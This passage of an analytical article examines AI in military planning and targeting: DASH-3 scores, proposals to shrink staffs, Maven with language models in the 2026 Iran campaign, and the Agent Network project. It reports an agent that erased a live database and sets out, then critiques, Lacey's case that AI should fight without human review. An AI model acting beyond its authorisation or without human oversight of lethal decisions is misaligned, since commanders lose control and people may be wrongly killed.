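That is too harsh on the software, because its makers can reuse the code, and the people's training took far longer than two weeks. The fairer cost to count is whatever someone has to repeat for each new operation, such as cleaning the spreadsheets and translating the commander's intent. Nobody has said how long this took the winning company. Suppose that it took four hours longer than the people spent reading their 20 pages. If both sides then worked through the problems one at a time, the totals would be as follows:

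| Problems solved with the same data | People, minutes per problem | Tool including preparation, minutes per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 241 |
| 14 | 19 | about 18 |
| 20 | 19 | 13 |
| 100 | 19 | about 3.4 |

On these invented figures, the tool overtakes the people at the fourteenth problem. After 100 problems it is between five and six times as fast, which is useful but well below the ratio of 19 or more that the published times imply. A headquarters that plans hundreds of strikes from the same weapons tables would gain a great deal. It would gain nothing on a single unexpected problem unless someone had prepared the data in advance. Without that preparation, a launcher that drives off within the hour would be gone long before the tool was ready.

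A staff could do much of the preparation in peacetime. Missile ranges don't change from day to day, so the staff could maintain one clean table and use it in every operation. The commander's intent and the list of available aircraft do change, but future software may be able to process them without human help. How close planning outside the experiment could come to the one-minute figure depends mainly on whether it can.

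Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told Breaking Defense after DASH-2 that a version of a sprint tool for actual operations would need more than two weeks of coding. Ohlund said that none of the companies' DASH-3 tools was ready for planning staffs to use or could replace human planners on its own.

### What the Air Force has not published

Some of these doubts would be easy to settle with figures that the Air Force probably has. Its public accounts of DASH-3 leave out:

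- how many people took part, and how many plans each side submitted
- who scored the plans, by what rules, and whether the scorers knew which plans came from software
- the scores of the other six tools
- the score of people working with the tools.

Who scored the plans matters because whether a plan is "tactically valid" is partly a matter of opinion. An officer who has spent two weeks helping to build a tool may favour its plans, and another may resent them. If a program did the scoring using the same spreadsheets as the tools, it would have favoured whichever side followed those spreadsheets more exactly. A simple precaution would be to put all the plans into one format and have officers from outside the experiment grade them without knowing the source.

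The most useful missing number is the score of people working with the tools, since that is how the Air Force says it will use them. The laboratory's questions for DASH-3 were mostly about the human-machine team, but the scores Henley reported compared the machine with the human. For DASH-1, Henley reported the teams' speed but not their error rate. In DASH-2, according to The War Zone, crews with software competed directly against crews without it. A team score for DASH-3 could be higher than 97 percent if the crews caught the tool's few mistakes. It could also be lower, because people sometimes overrule good advice, and studies have not always found that people working with AI do better than the software alone.

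The Air Force Research Laboratory doesn't appear to have released a technical report on DASH-3, though one may exist inside the government. For the 2024 sprint, the U.S. Air Force promised to share the results with the participants and its own officials, but did not mention the public. In its request for DASH-3, the laboratory named the four criteria but not how they would be scored, and said that details of the experiment would accompany the request. The public description of the 2026 sprint on FedOps has no scoring criteria.

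The public figures may also be provisional. Henley introduced those from DASH-3 as "initial results". In the 2024 sprint, eight companies and a military team had three days to refine their tools. Cannon told JBSA News that the results so far "certainly exceeded human ability", but that the data were not yet good enough "to make any final assertions". The 97 percent figure was announced more than a year later, and the Air Force doesn't seem to have published final figures for either sprint.

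## Replacing a task, a staff or a general

The Air Force emphasized cooperation when it first presented the DASH-3 scores. Henley subtitled the January 5, 2026 release "A collaborative effort across borders" and quoted First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a participant, as saying that "the AI didn't replace us". Within a week, Breaking Defense reported the same scores and wrote in its headline that AI tools "outperform human planners".

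That was a stronger claim than in September 2025, when Breaking Defense's headline on DASH-2 credited AI only with speed. It had some basis, because the Air Force was now claiming that AI was more accurate too. A line under the January headline explained that this was the best of several tools, and the article included Col. John Ohlund's caveats.

Some coverage reported the headline result without its caveats. Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners in Advanced Battle Management* (2026) describes the human planners as "experienced officers" and says the tools produced "higher-quality tactical options", but some of the participants were junior, and the score measured only viability.

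ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, was more modest, comparing the tools to Siri. Irina Tsukerman, who runs a threat-assessment firm, told the site that "the machine does not command". But the article repeated the scores without saying who the people were or how the company had prepared its data.

Writers who asked whether AI could replace generals mostly relied on evidence other than the DASH results. Lacey, a writer on war, forecasts that AI will run operations because human commanders will be too slow. An article in Military Strategy Magazine uses a fictional scene in which an officer has thirty seconds to authorise an attack that a machine recommends, although she senses that the enemy wants NATO to fire first. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that AI is changing how commanders decide, citing the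 Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and its plan to put commercial language models on its networks. The essay appeared two weeks after the DASH-3 release but didn't mention the experiment.

Ohlund was talking about planners, not generals, when he said that none of the tools was ready for use or a standalone replacement. He expects the tools to become microservices that plug into a larger command-and-control system. More work could make them ready, but his point about replacement may hold for longer, because a program built for one function can't do a planner's whole job. Still, a headquarters that installed many such programs might need fewer planners.

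"Replace" can therefore mean that a machine can do one task, that a staff can manage with fewer people, or that a machine can hold command, and each claim needs different evidence.

### A machine that does one task

The Air Force makes this claim about generating courses of action, and DASH-3 supports it for problems that somebody has prepared. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, three captains describe using AI for different tasks on the staff of an Army brigade in the 101st Airborne Division during an exercise in Louisiana. Once, the plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while software transcribed the discussion. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order in the Army's required format.

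The staff also used AI to extract tasks and deadlines from the division's order, draft the mission analysis, update timelines when the plan changed, and suggest awkward questions for planning meetings. The staff completed three full orders in about 23 hours each. An Army headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to the units below it, so 23 hours of planning meets that rule if the operation starts at least 69 hours after the order arrives. The captains say most brigades are much slower, but they were describing their own work and had no second brigade to compare it with.

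The captains didn't ask AI for courses of action. The commander, the operations officer and the plans officer worked those out by hand, because the captains think this stage depends on tactical imagination and the commander's sense of acceptable risk. The brigade therefore automated much of the writing but left people to devise the plan, which the tools did in DASH-3. The captains can't show that people did it better, since they never tested the software on it. The problems also differed, because the DASH-3 briefing gave each missile's chance of hitting its target, while a brigade has to decide for itself which part of a battle will be decisive.

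The brigade's tools made mistakes even in the clerical work. They got unit names wrong, added control measures that weren't in the original order, and gave travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors.

A machine can take over a task without anyone losing a job. The captains don't report that their staff got smaller, and they spent the time they saved on the plan itself. Suppose drafting takes a quarter of an eight-person section's working time. Software that did all the drafting would free the equivalent of two people's time, and the commander could either cut two posts or keep all eight people to check the drafts and think harder about the enemy.

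### A smaller staff

In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) argue for cutting posts in the part of a headquarters that produces information, and largely keeping the part that coordinates the information and takes responsibility for it. They start from the DASH-3 scores, with caveats about the winning company's data preparation and the shortness of the sprint. They argue that software, given a prepared problem, produced usable options so quickly that armies should reconsider how many people a headquarters needs.

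Staffs exist because no commander can take in all the intelligence, supply figures and reports from the front. Armies divide this material among sections, and each section turns its share into advice. Richards and Arrington argue that if software can do much of this intermediate work, fewer people could do the rest. They expect the main savings in combining intelligence reports and maintaining running estimates.

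A running estimate is a staff section's constantly updated assessment of its area, such as supply or intelligence, and of what the situation there allows the commander to do. Richards and Arrington call it the basic unit of staff work and would start with it. They cite an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need, so the present method could be improved.

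In the operation to keep a port open, for example, the supply section's estimate might show 400,000 litres of aviation fuel and daily use of 50,000 litres. That is enough for eight days, and a tanker ship is due in six. Then the operations section adds patrols, which raises daily use to 80,000 litres. The fuel will now run out in five days, a day before the ship arrives. In a traditional staff, someone has to notice the new flying programme, redo the sum and correct the briefing slide. Software connected to both sections' records could do this at once, and could do the same for missiles, spare parts and the crews' hours of rest.

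The headquarters would still be short of fuel. Someone would have to persuade the operations officer to drop some patrols, ask another headquarters for fuel, or tell the commander about the risk. Someone would also have to take responsibility for the figure of 400,000 litres, which would be wrong if a missile had hit a storage tank and nobody had recorded it. Under Richards and Arrington's proposal, the section might lose two people who maintain the figures and keep the officer who argues about the patrols.

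In practice, producing information and coordinating it may be hard to separate. A sergeant who phones the fuel depot every morning to update a spreadsheet may also be the first to hear about a damaged tank. DASH-3 also gives the proposal only indirect support, because its tools generated courses of action and didn't maintain running estimates.

Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, would divide the work almost the other way round. Canter, a civilian planner at the Pentagon, writes about the action officers there, who draft papers, prepare briefings and get other offices to agree to them. He splits their work into five stages: receiving a requirement, assigning it, analysing the problem, producing a paper or plan, and carrying it out. He expects AI to do best at assignment, which means working out whose job something is. That is a kind of coordination, which Richards and Arrington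 would mostly leave to people. He considers analysis the riskiest stage to automate, because officers who let a model frame a problem may be unable to explain their conclusions.

Canter's example is a failed order to merge several streams of military reporting into a new decision-support tool. A senior official signed it days before leaving office and listed no contact. The order went to several wrong offices and reached Canter weeks late. An AI tool could have sent it to the right desk on the first day. But the project depended on technology that didn't exist, and Canter thinks it would have failed anyway. Canter also thinks too much automation might have made a bad idea look official.

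The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of work in mind. The fuel estimate repeats the same calculation every day, while Canter's order had no clear precedent. A headquarters could sensibly give the first kind of work to software and the second to people. Intelligence, where Richards and Arrington also expect large savings, is harder to divide this way. Most reports about the missile launcher under the trees will be routine, but one may give reason to think it is a decoy, and then somebody has to rethink the problem much as Canter recommends. Canter doesn't propose cutting posts, and would add some for people who check the AI's output and specialists who can explain the tools to everyone else.

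Benjamin Jensen, a scholar and Army reserve officer, makes a bolder case in *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, a 2025 article from American University. He writes that AI agents "can shrink the staff while also making it more effective". He argues that headquarters have grown so large that they are hard to coordinate and easy to find. A satellite image of a brigade training in California shows its command posts as bright patches of electronic emissions, and in Ukraine, large Russian command posts that stayed in one place became targets. By this argument, a smaller staff is worth having even if it plans no better, because it is more likely to survive.

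*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, by Jensen and Strohmeyer, describes the research behind the article, which compared three designs for an AI-assisted staff in scenarios of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, a missile bombardment and an invasion. The best design in each was the "adaptive" one, in which people and AI agents continuously revise the plan and give the commander several options. The comparison helps in choosing between AI-assisted staffs, but it doesn't show that any of them would outperform an existing staff, or how many posts that staff could lose. The Pentagon's AI office funded the work, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, so a test by someone with less at stake would help.

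*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched, in exercises, the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. The corps used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform for combining intelligence, managing targets and planning strikes. Probasco left out operational details, so readers can't tell what "performance" included. The count of 20 also covers only the targeting cell, and probably not the people elsewhere who gather the satellite images and maintain the software.

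The head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery later went further, saying that the 20 people could "match and even exceed" the older cell, Breaking Defense reported.

### Spare people and a pilot headquarters

Richards and Arrington warn that a staff can become too small. Some duplication among people keeps a headquarters working when the enemy cuts a network link or a section loses its chief during a crisis. As an invented example, suppose a headquarters has six sections, each section needs at least one qualified officer to work, and each officer has a 10 percent chance of being out of action on a bad day.

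| Officers in each section | Officers in total | Chance that all six sections keep working |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 99 percent |
| 2 | 12 | 94 percent |
| 1 | 6 | 53 percent |

A staff cut from 18 officers to 12 loses about five percentage points, and a staff cut from 12 to 6 loses about 41. A headquarters that had no trouble with its first round of cuts could therefore be badly wrong to expect the same from the next.

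The table assumes that officers are lost independently of one another. If one missile destroys the whole headquarters, a section with three officers is no safer than a section with one. That risk favours smaller staffs, which can spread out more easily and give off fewer signals. But if all six sections depend on the same network for their AI tools and it fails, they all lose those tools at once, and a small staff has few people to do the work by hand.

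Jensen and Strohmeyer want people to be able to take over when networks fail, which limits how far their smaller staff can shrink. The captains in Louisiana had a working, unclassified network that nobody was attacking, and they advise brigades to rehearse planning without the tools. A sensible minimum staff might be enough people to do the essential work by hand, however slowly, until the network came back. Officers would also need to keep practicing planning, because they may lose the skill if software does most of the work.

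Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to try out different AI-assisted staffs at one pilot headquarters. A pilot would show how such a staff copes with months of ordinary work, but a single headquarters might do well simply because it had unusually good officers or received a lot of attention. Scale AI proposes comparing staffs with and without AI in every major wargame that uses it. The company has an obvious interest in the result, though a fair comparison could also embarrass it.

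The two proposals would work better together. The combined test would need to compare a full staff without AI, a full staff with AI and a smaller staff with AI on the same problem, with the network failing partway through. Without the full staff with AI, nobody could tell whether a good result from the smaller staff came from the AI or from having fewer people to coordinate.

### Whether any armed force has cut staff posts because of AI

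No armed force appears to have said publicly that it cut staff posts because of AI. The clearest evidence comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a briefing for Congress, which reports finding no Pentagon statement that it intends to use AI to reduce "end strength", the maximum size of the armed forces. But the Army could cut staff posts without reducing end strength by moving officers from headquarters to combat units. The briefing suggests that AI might let some headquarters operate with fewer people, but that new work in cybersecurity and in monitoring the software might offset the savings.

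In 2025, the U.S. Army's *Letter to the Force* announced that the Army was eliminating 1,000 staff positions at its own headquarters and adding AI to command posts. It said the cuts were needed to fill combat units with soldiers. The cuts and the AI also seem to affect different headquarters. According to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth tasks Army to transform to leaner, more lethal force*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants AI-driven command and control by 2027 at theatre, corps and division headquarters, which command forces in the field.

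The Pentagon also eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, and a watchdog found that it hadn't assessed the effects (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*). Only some of these jobs can have been staff work. But if the Pentagon doesn't know what its offices lost, it will have trouble telling whether AI has made up for it.

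Breaking Defense has reported that the Pentagon's stated aim is to give commanders and staffs virtual assistants, not to replace them. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) expects technical limits, institutional inertia and integration difficulties to slow the adoption of even software-only AI tools. Headquarters may also cut staff without announcing it, by leaving posts empty as their tools improve.

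### A machine in command

The United States is cutting its generals, but not to replace them with machines. In September 2026, Hegseth confirmed that the armed forces would cut 20 percent of their generals and admirals, about 160 of some 800 posts, by January 1, 2027. He called it "accountability and long overdue", according to ABC News' *Hegseth confirms the US military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026). In the same speech he announced a new command for drones and other robots, to be led by a four-star officer.

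A machine in command would have to set the purpose of an operation, accept the risks and give orders that people carry out. The experiments provide almost no evidence about whether a machine could do this. In DASH-3, the briefing included the commander's intent, so no tool had to decide the operation's purpose. The brigade in Louisiana didn't use AI to set the intent, authorise fire, accept risk or sign orders.

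A commander given better courses of action would still have a good deal to do. The Cove, an Australian Army site, describes a battlegroup commander who analyses the staff's options, directs the final plan and changes tactics during the battle. DASH-3 tested only the production of options.

Annett and Giordano describe a less obvious way for a commander to lose control. The commander may keep full authority while software determines which data matter and which options appear on the screen. In the launcher example, the commander might see three good routes for the bomber. Leaving the launcher alone and delaying the convoy for a day might be better, but the tool doesn't list that option because it started with a target and a weapon.

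Human staffs must also leave things out, since no commander can consider everything. But a commander can ask a staff officer which ideas the section rejected and why, and would need a way to find out the same about the software. Annett and Giordano want military doctrine to specify where AI may inform or speed up a decision, and they want the commander to remain responsible for the result.

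## How fast AI-assisted targeting has become

Unlike the DASH prototypes, the Maven Smart System that the 18th Airborne Corps tried out in exercises is in daily use and has been used in a war. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Maven to help find and attack targets in the campaign, which the Americans called Operation Epic Fury.

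Officials have published several figures on the pace of that campaign. These measure how many targets American forces struck, not how quickly anyone planned a strike.

### How Maven supports a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use software to search drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. The Maven Smart System grew out of that work. The Washington think tank CSIS gives the fullest public description of the system in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The system combines many sources of intelligence on one map, and CENTCOM's version used 179 in 2024. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said that before such software, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

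For the missile launcher under the trees, the steps would be roughly as follows:

1. Computer-vision models, which are programs trained to recognise objects in images, find something like a launcher in the drone's video and put a yellow box around it. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.
2. The user selects the launcher as a target and can compare the video with other sources on the same map, such as radar and intercepted signals.
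3. The software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could attack it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A pair of fighters might be ten minutes away but nearly out of fuel, while a bomber needs half an hour and has plenty.
4. The user chooses one and sends the order from the same screen.
5. Drones or other sensors watch the strike, and the user judges from their pictures whether the launcher needs a second attack.

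The third step is close to what the DASH-2 tools did. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes a March 2026 talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley said that Maven also drafts courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. He said that the work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand. Some of the time Maven saves is therefore time that people spent copying data between systems rather than thinking.

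These steps come largely from public demonstrations, in which a user deals with one new target. CENTCOM prepares a large campaign differently. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* describes how intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no strike" list of schools, hospitals and similar places. A "weaponeer" then chooses a munition for each target, and lawyers review the targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) explains that planners turn the database into a war plan, which operations staff turn into orders for aircraft. Maven can shorten several of these stages, but Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

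### What the language model did

In late 2024, Palantir added Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, to Maven. Journalists' accounts of its use in Iran differ. According to The Decoder, The Washington Post reported that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, says the Pentagon reportedly used AI to evaluate whether attacks were legal. Klare writes that commanders can ask the combined system for a list of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance, then get a new list within minutes of an attack.

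Defense One describes a smaller role for Claude, as a sophisticated interface that helps the other programs work together but doesn't directly recommend targets. Maven could already combine data and assess damage before it had any language model.

The two accounts may describe the same thing. If an officer types a request for the ten most important radar stations, Claude might pass the request to an older program that does the ranking, then present the answer in plain English. To the officer, Claude would appear to have done the ranking. The published reports don't establish which program ranked the targets, so it is unclear whether a language model's judgement affected the choice.

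An unnamed official at the agency that analyses satellite imagery told Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, those gains would make targeting 50 times as fast. CSIS repeats the claim without saying how long targeting originally took or what the official measured, so the claim is hard to interpret.

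### Where the Iran figures come from

Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first figure at a press briefing on March 2, where he described an attack on "more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours", according to the Department of War's transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*.

The second figure, 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, attracted attention in June because of a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, had sued xAI over the gas turbines that power the data centres for its Grok model. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the case and attached a sworn declaration by Stanley that contained the figure. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, had already said in early March that his forces hit nearly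 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions in under 100 hours, according to Israel National News. He probably said it in the video update that CENTCOM (2026) published on March 3.

The Justice Department's lawyers wrote that Grok, working through Maven, had enabled these strikes. But Stanley, quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, credited Maven with the strikes and Grok with "greatly increased operational efficiency". Even that role for Grok is doubtful in the first 96 hours, because the government ended its contracts with Anthropic only at the end of February, and Pakistan Today (2026) notes that the change to other models wasn't immediate. On March 6, The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) cited the Post's report that the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready. Emil Michael, a senior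 Pentagon official, said that the department had relied on a single AI vendor and couldn't easily switch on others. Grok may have done some work elsewhere in the system, but the government had a reason to emphasise it, since it was arguing that shutting down xAI's turbines would endanger national security.

The third figure, more than 13,000 targets, appeared in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) on April 6, the 38th day of the campaign. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) repeated it after the ceasefire. Both documents give the number of targets, which people often call 13,000 strikes even though one target can take several weapons.

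Dividing the minutes in each period by the number of targets gives the average interval between targets. For the first day, that is 1,440 ÷ 1,000, or 1.44 minutes.

| Period | Targets struck | Average interval between targets |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1.4 minutes |
| First 96 hours | about 2,000 | 2.9 minutes |
| 38 days | more than 13,000 | 4.2 minutes |

The weapons counts are less consistent. Caine said on March 2 that American forces had delivered "tens of thousands" of pieces of ordnance, while Cooper counted a little over 2,000 munitions a day or so later. Caine may have included smaller items such as gun rounds, or he may have misspoken.

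### Why the intervals are not decision times

Sandboxx, a military news site, reported that American and Israeli forces were hitting a target every 100 seconds on average. A headquarters works on many targets at once, so officers can spend longer than that on each one. In the same way, a car factory can finish a car every minute, even though each car takes much longer to build, because hundreds are on the line at once.

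CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the deliberate planning of each day's flights follows a decades-old 72-hour cycle. Over the 38 days, American forces struck about 342 targets a day, or one every 4.2 minutes. If every target had gone through the full three days, forces would still have struck at that rate, with about 1,026 targets (342 a day multiplied by three days) in preparation at any moment.

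The same interval also fits a very hasty process. If 50 officers each reviewed targets for 12 hours a day, they would have 600 hours for 342 targets, or about an hour and three-quarters per target. Five officers working the same hours would have about ten and a half minutes per target. The Pentagon hasn't said how many people reviewed targets or how long they took, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

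A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that AI compressed human deliberation in the campaign "to the vanishing point". It cites the 1,000 targets and Cooper's remarks on speed, but neither can establish this. RUSI's own researchers are more careful, writing in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear.

The worry is better founded for targets that appeared during the fighting. Caine said on April 8 that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 were "dynamic" targets, which emerged in real time and which forces "immediately addressed", according to The Free Press Journal. That is about one every 14 minutes. Officers can't spend three days on a launcher that will drive off within the hour, so they must have decided on many of these targets quickly. It would be useful to know how long forces took from detection to attack and how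 much of that time a person spent checking, but Caine gave neither figure.

### What aircraft, munitions and prepared lists explain

For the other 9,000 or so targets, much of the work could have happened before the war. Caine called the attack the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against these targets. Hvylya reports that the Israeli military said it had worked with the Americans "for thousands of hours" on a bank of targets. The White House's breakdown includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and more than 1,450 in the defence industry, and many of those must have been buildings planners could locate well in advance. A list prepared early can still contain errors. The school in Minab that US forces hit on the first day had apparently stayed in their records as part of a military base.

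The United States had also spent 30 days moving forces into the region. Cooper counted more than 50,000 troops, 200 fighters and two aircraft carriers, and more than 100 aircraft took off in the first wave. Some B-2 bombers flew a 37-hour round trip from the United States. If the outward leg took about half that time, they took off some 18 hours before dropping their bombs, so a tool that picks a target in seconds would have made little difference to when they arrived.

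CENTCOM counted more than 1,250 targets struck in the first 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. The first-day and 48-hour counts are both minimums, but they suggest that American forces hit only about 250 targets on the second day, a quarter of the first day's total. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that the rate later settled at 300 to 500 a day, and it averaged 273 a day in the last two weeks, according to The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026). Maven presumably worked as well on the second day as on the first, but the forces had used up much of their advantage in ready aircraft, loaded missiles and finished plans.

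Earlier campaigns make it harder still to attribute the number of targets on the first day to software. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Cooper described the first day as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, in Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If he meant targets, the Americans managed about half as many then, without Maven. Israel claimed 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2024 campaign in Lebanon, according to WDEF's *US-Israel conducted more strikes per day in Iran*, although Israel also uses AI for targeting. The tenfold claim makes more sense if it refers to labour, since Probasco reported the large saving in labour in the corps's exercises.

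AI does seem to have sped up at least three things in Iran:

- Capt. Timothy Hawkins, a CENTCOM spokesman, said that AI did the first screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification, as Jewish World Review reports. Gen. Joseph Votel, who ran CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command had often left information "on the floor" because it had too few analysts. Software that searches this material may find targets that people would have missed altogether.
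- When a target changes, so may the aircraft, the weapons, the crew roster and the fuel. AI can work through these effects almost at once, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder summarises.
- AI also combines pictures, radar and heat readings to assess damage, which helps staff decide what to attack next.

Replanning and damage assessment matter most once a campaign is under way and the first target list is running out. AI may therefore have contributed more to sustaining several hundred targets a day in March than to the 1,000 on the first day, the figure usually associated with it. Showing this would require comparing similar forces with and without Maven, and no such comparison is public.

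### Days into seconds, or weeks into hours

In *Written Statement for the Record*, submitted to a House subcommittee on May 14, Stanley (2026) writes that Maven and a related data platform enabled forces to strike more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". On the next page, he writes that the time CENTCOM needs to synchronise targeting fell "from weeks to hours". Going from one day to one second is an 86,400-fold speed-up, while going from one week to one hour is a 168-fold speed-up.

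The two claims are probably about different parts of the work. Cooper said in March that AI tools turned some processes from "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", and gave sifting through data as an example. Synchronising means coordinating aircraft, tankers, weapons and approvals, and much of that still depends on people and on how fast aircraft fly.

Speeding up one part of a job saves only the time that part used to take. Suppose a strike took 48 hours, half spent searching for data and half on review, coordination and flying. If software cuts the search to one second, the search is 86,400 times as fast, but the whole strike is only about twice as fast because the other 24 hours remain. For a whole headquarters, Stanley's "weeks to hours" is the more believable figure. It is still a very large gain, although he doesn't explain how anyone measured it.

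### Agent Network

In June 2026, the Pentagon announced a project meant to further speed up the early part of this process. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Stanley's office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The main contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents.

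According to the Pentagon, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". In the Maven demonstrations, a user clicks on a target and then views ways to attack it. An agent could detect a launcher and present three ways to destroy it without being asked. A commander would still decide whether to attack, but the agent would have picked out that launcher from everything in the feeds, which is a kind of selection. In Col. John Ohlund's terms, the commander would be "on the loop".

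Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commands new target options ‘within seconds’* includes several objections, among them an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, that some tasks are too complex for language models. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, the small piece of text it reads or writes. Sikka argues that if a task needs more computation than the model's tokens allow, the model can't avoid making something up. For instance, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair 20 aircraft with 20 targets, so no model could write them all out and compare them.

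An agent can work around this limit fairly easily by handing the pairing to ordinary scheduling software, which finds a good answer without trying every combination. Missing information is harder to work around. More computation won't reveal that a building is now a clinic if nobody has recorded the change.

Illia Pashkov, who runs SINT Labs, is more worried about supervision. He has seen agents compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon, but he also pointed to a company whose agent erased a live database. He thinks the danger is a confident agent without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". A Pentagon intelligence-security official outside the project told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing them all would be nearly impossible. The department already had more than 60,000 agents on its general AI platform in May,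 according to Stanley. Most probably do office work, but 50 people each examining ten a day would need 120 working days to check them all once.

The Pentagon promises rigorous testing of Agent Network, but its announcement gives a time for producing options and none for checking them. If agents offered a new option every two minutes and an officer needed ten minutes to check each, a headquarters would need five officers checking constantly. With three, it would have to let options pile up, ignore some, or cut each check to six minutes.

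## The argument that human commanders will be too slow

A headquarters that receives more options than its officers can check could stop checking them. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, thinks the winning side will do so. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he predicts that AI will control at least the decisive early engagements of wars after 2030, and that any country that keeps people in the loop (approving decisions), or even on the loop (supervising them), will lose.

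### Lacey's case for removing people

Lacey imagines a war that opens with software agents attacking each other's networks. Millions of cheap drones attack at the same time, some sent only to reveal enemy defenses. Other agents command the drones, and some travel with the swarms in case communications fail. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 at the first, an agent reassigns some of the remaining 9,000. An agent with more authority could abandon operations in the Taiwan Strait and look for better opportunities elsewhere. Lacey thinks that no person could follow such a fight, and that a side that slowed down to let someone intervene would lose its forces.

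His argument has four premises:

1. Machines decide faster than people can review their decisions.
2. The side that decides faster wins.
3. Rivals will remove their own people.
4. The machines will be good enough to fight without them.

If rivals kept their human commanders, the United States could keep its own without falling behind. The argument therefore depends on the claim that rivals will replace theirs, as well as on claims about machines.

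Lacey first makes all this conditional on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people. He also expects such models to improve themselves without human help. He cites forecasts by heads of AI companies that range from 2026 to 2030, and allows until 2035 in case they are too optimistic. But he then writes that even if AGI never arrived, it would make little difference to people planning future wars. In his view, war is a matter of "mathematical attrition", and the US armed forces have recorded enough exercises, tests and simulations to train a specialised equivalent. In August 2026, he thought this equivalent might arrive before Christmas.

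Lacey's main evidence from an actual war is the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran, which he credits to Maven and Claude, but that total doesn't show how quickly anyone decided on a strike. He also cites a Pentagon research agency's finding that one person could control 110 drones 97 percent of the time, and dismisses that number as far too small for the war he expects. At that ratio, three million drones would need about 27,000 controllers, which a large army could supply. Coordinating that many controllers would be harder, and this is a better reason to think people would be too slow than the number of drones.

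### Kendall's case for letting the better shooter decide

Frank Kendall, who as Air Force secretary set up the team that later ran the DASH experiments, makes a narrower argument. At a Mitchell Institute event on July 16, 2026, he said to "let the AI do it" once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, according to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026). He added that "you got to be confident of that".

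One of Kendall's examples was a rifleman on a range deciding which pop-up targets to shoot. He finds it easy to imagine AI doing this perfectly, and it would never be tired or afraid. He also described flying in an F-16 controlled by AI during a mock dogfight against an experienced pilot. The aircraft had to stay above 10,000 feet, and each time it reached that limit, the AI pulled up and immediately resumed the manoeuvre. Kendall concluded that the AI was already as good as the best pilots at this, and would beat a tired or inexperienced one.

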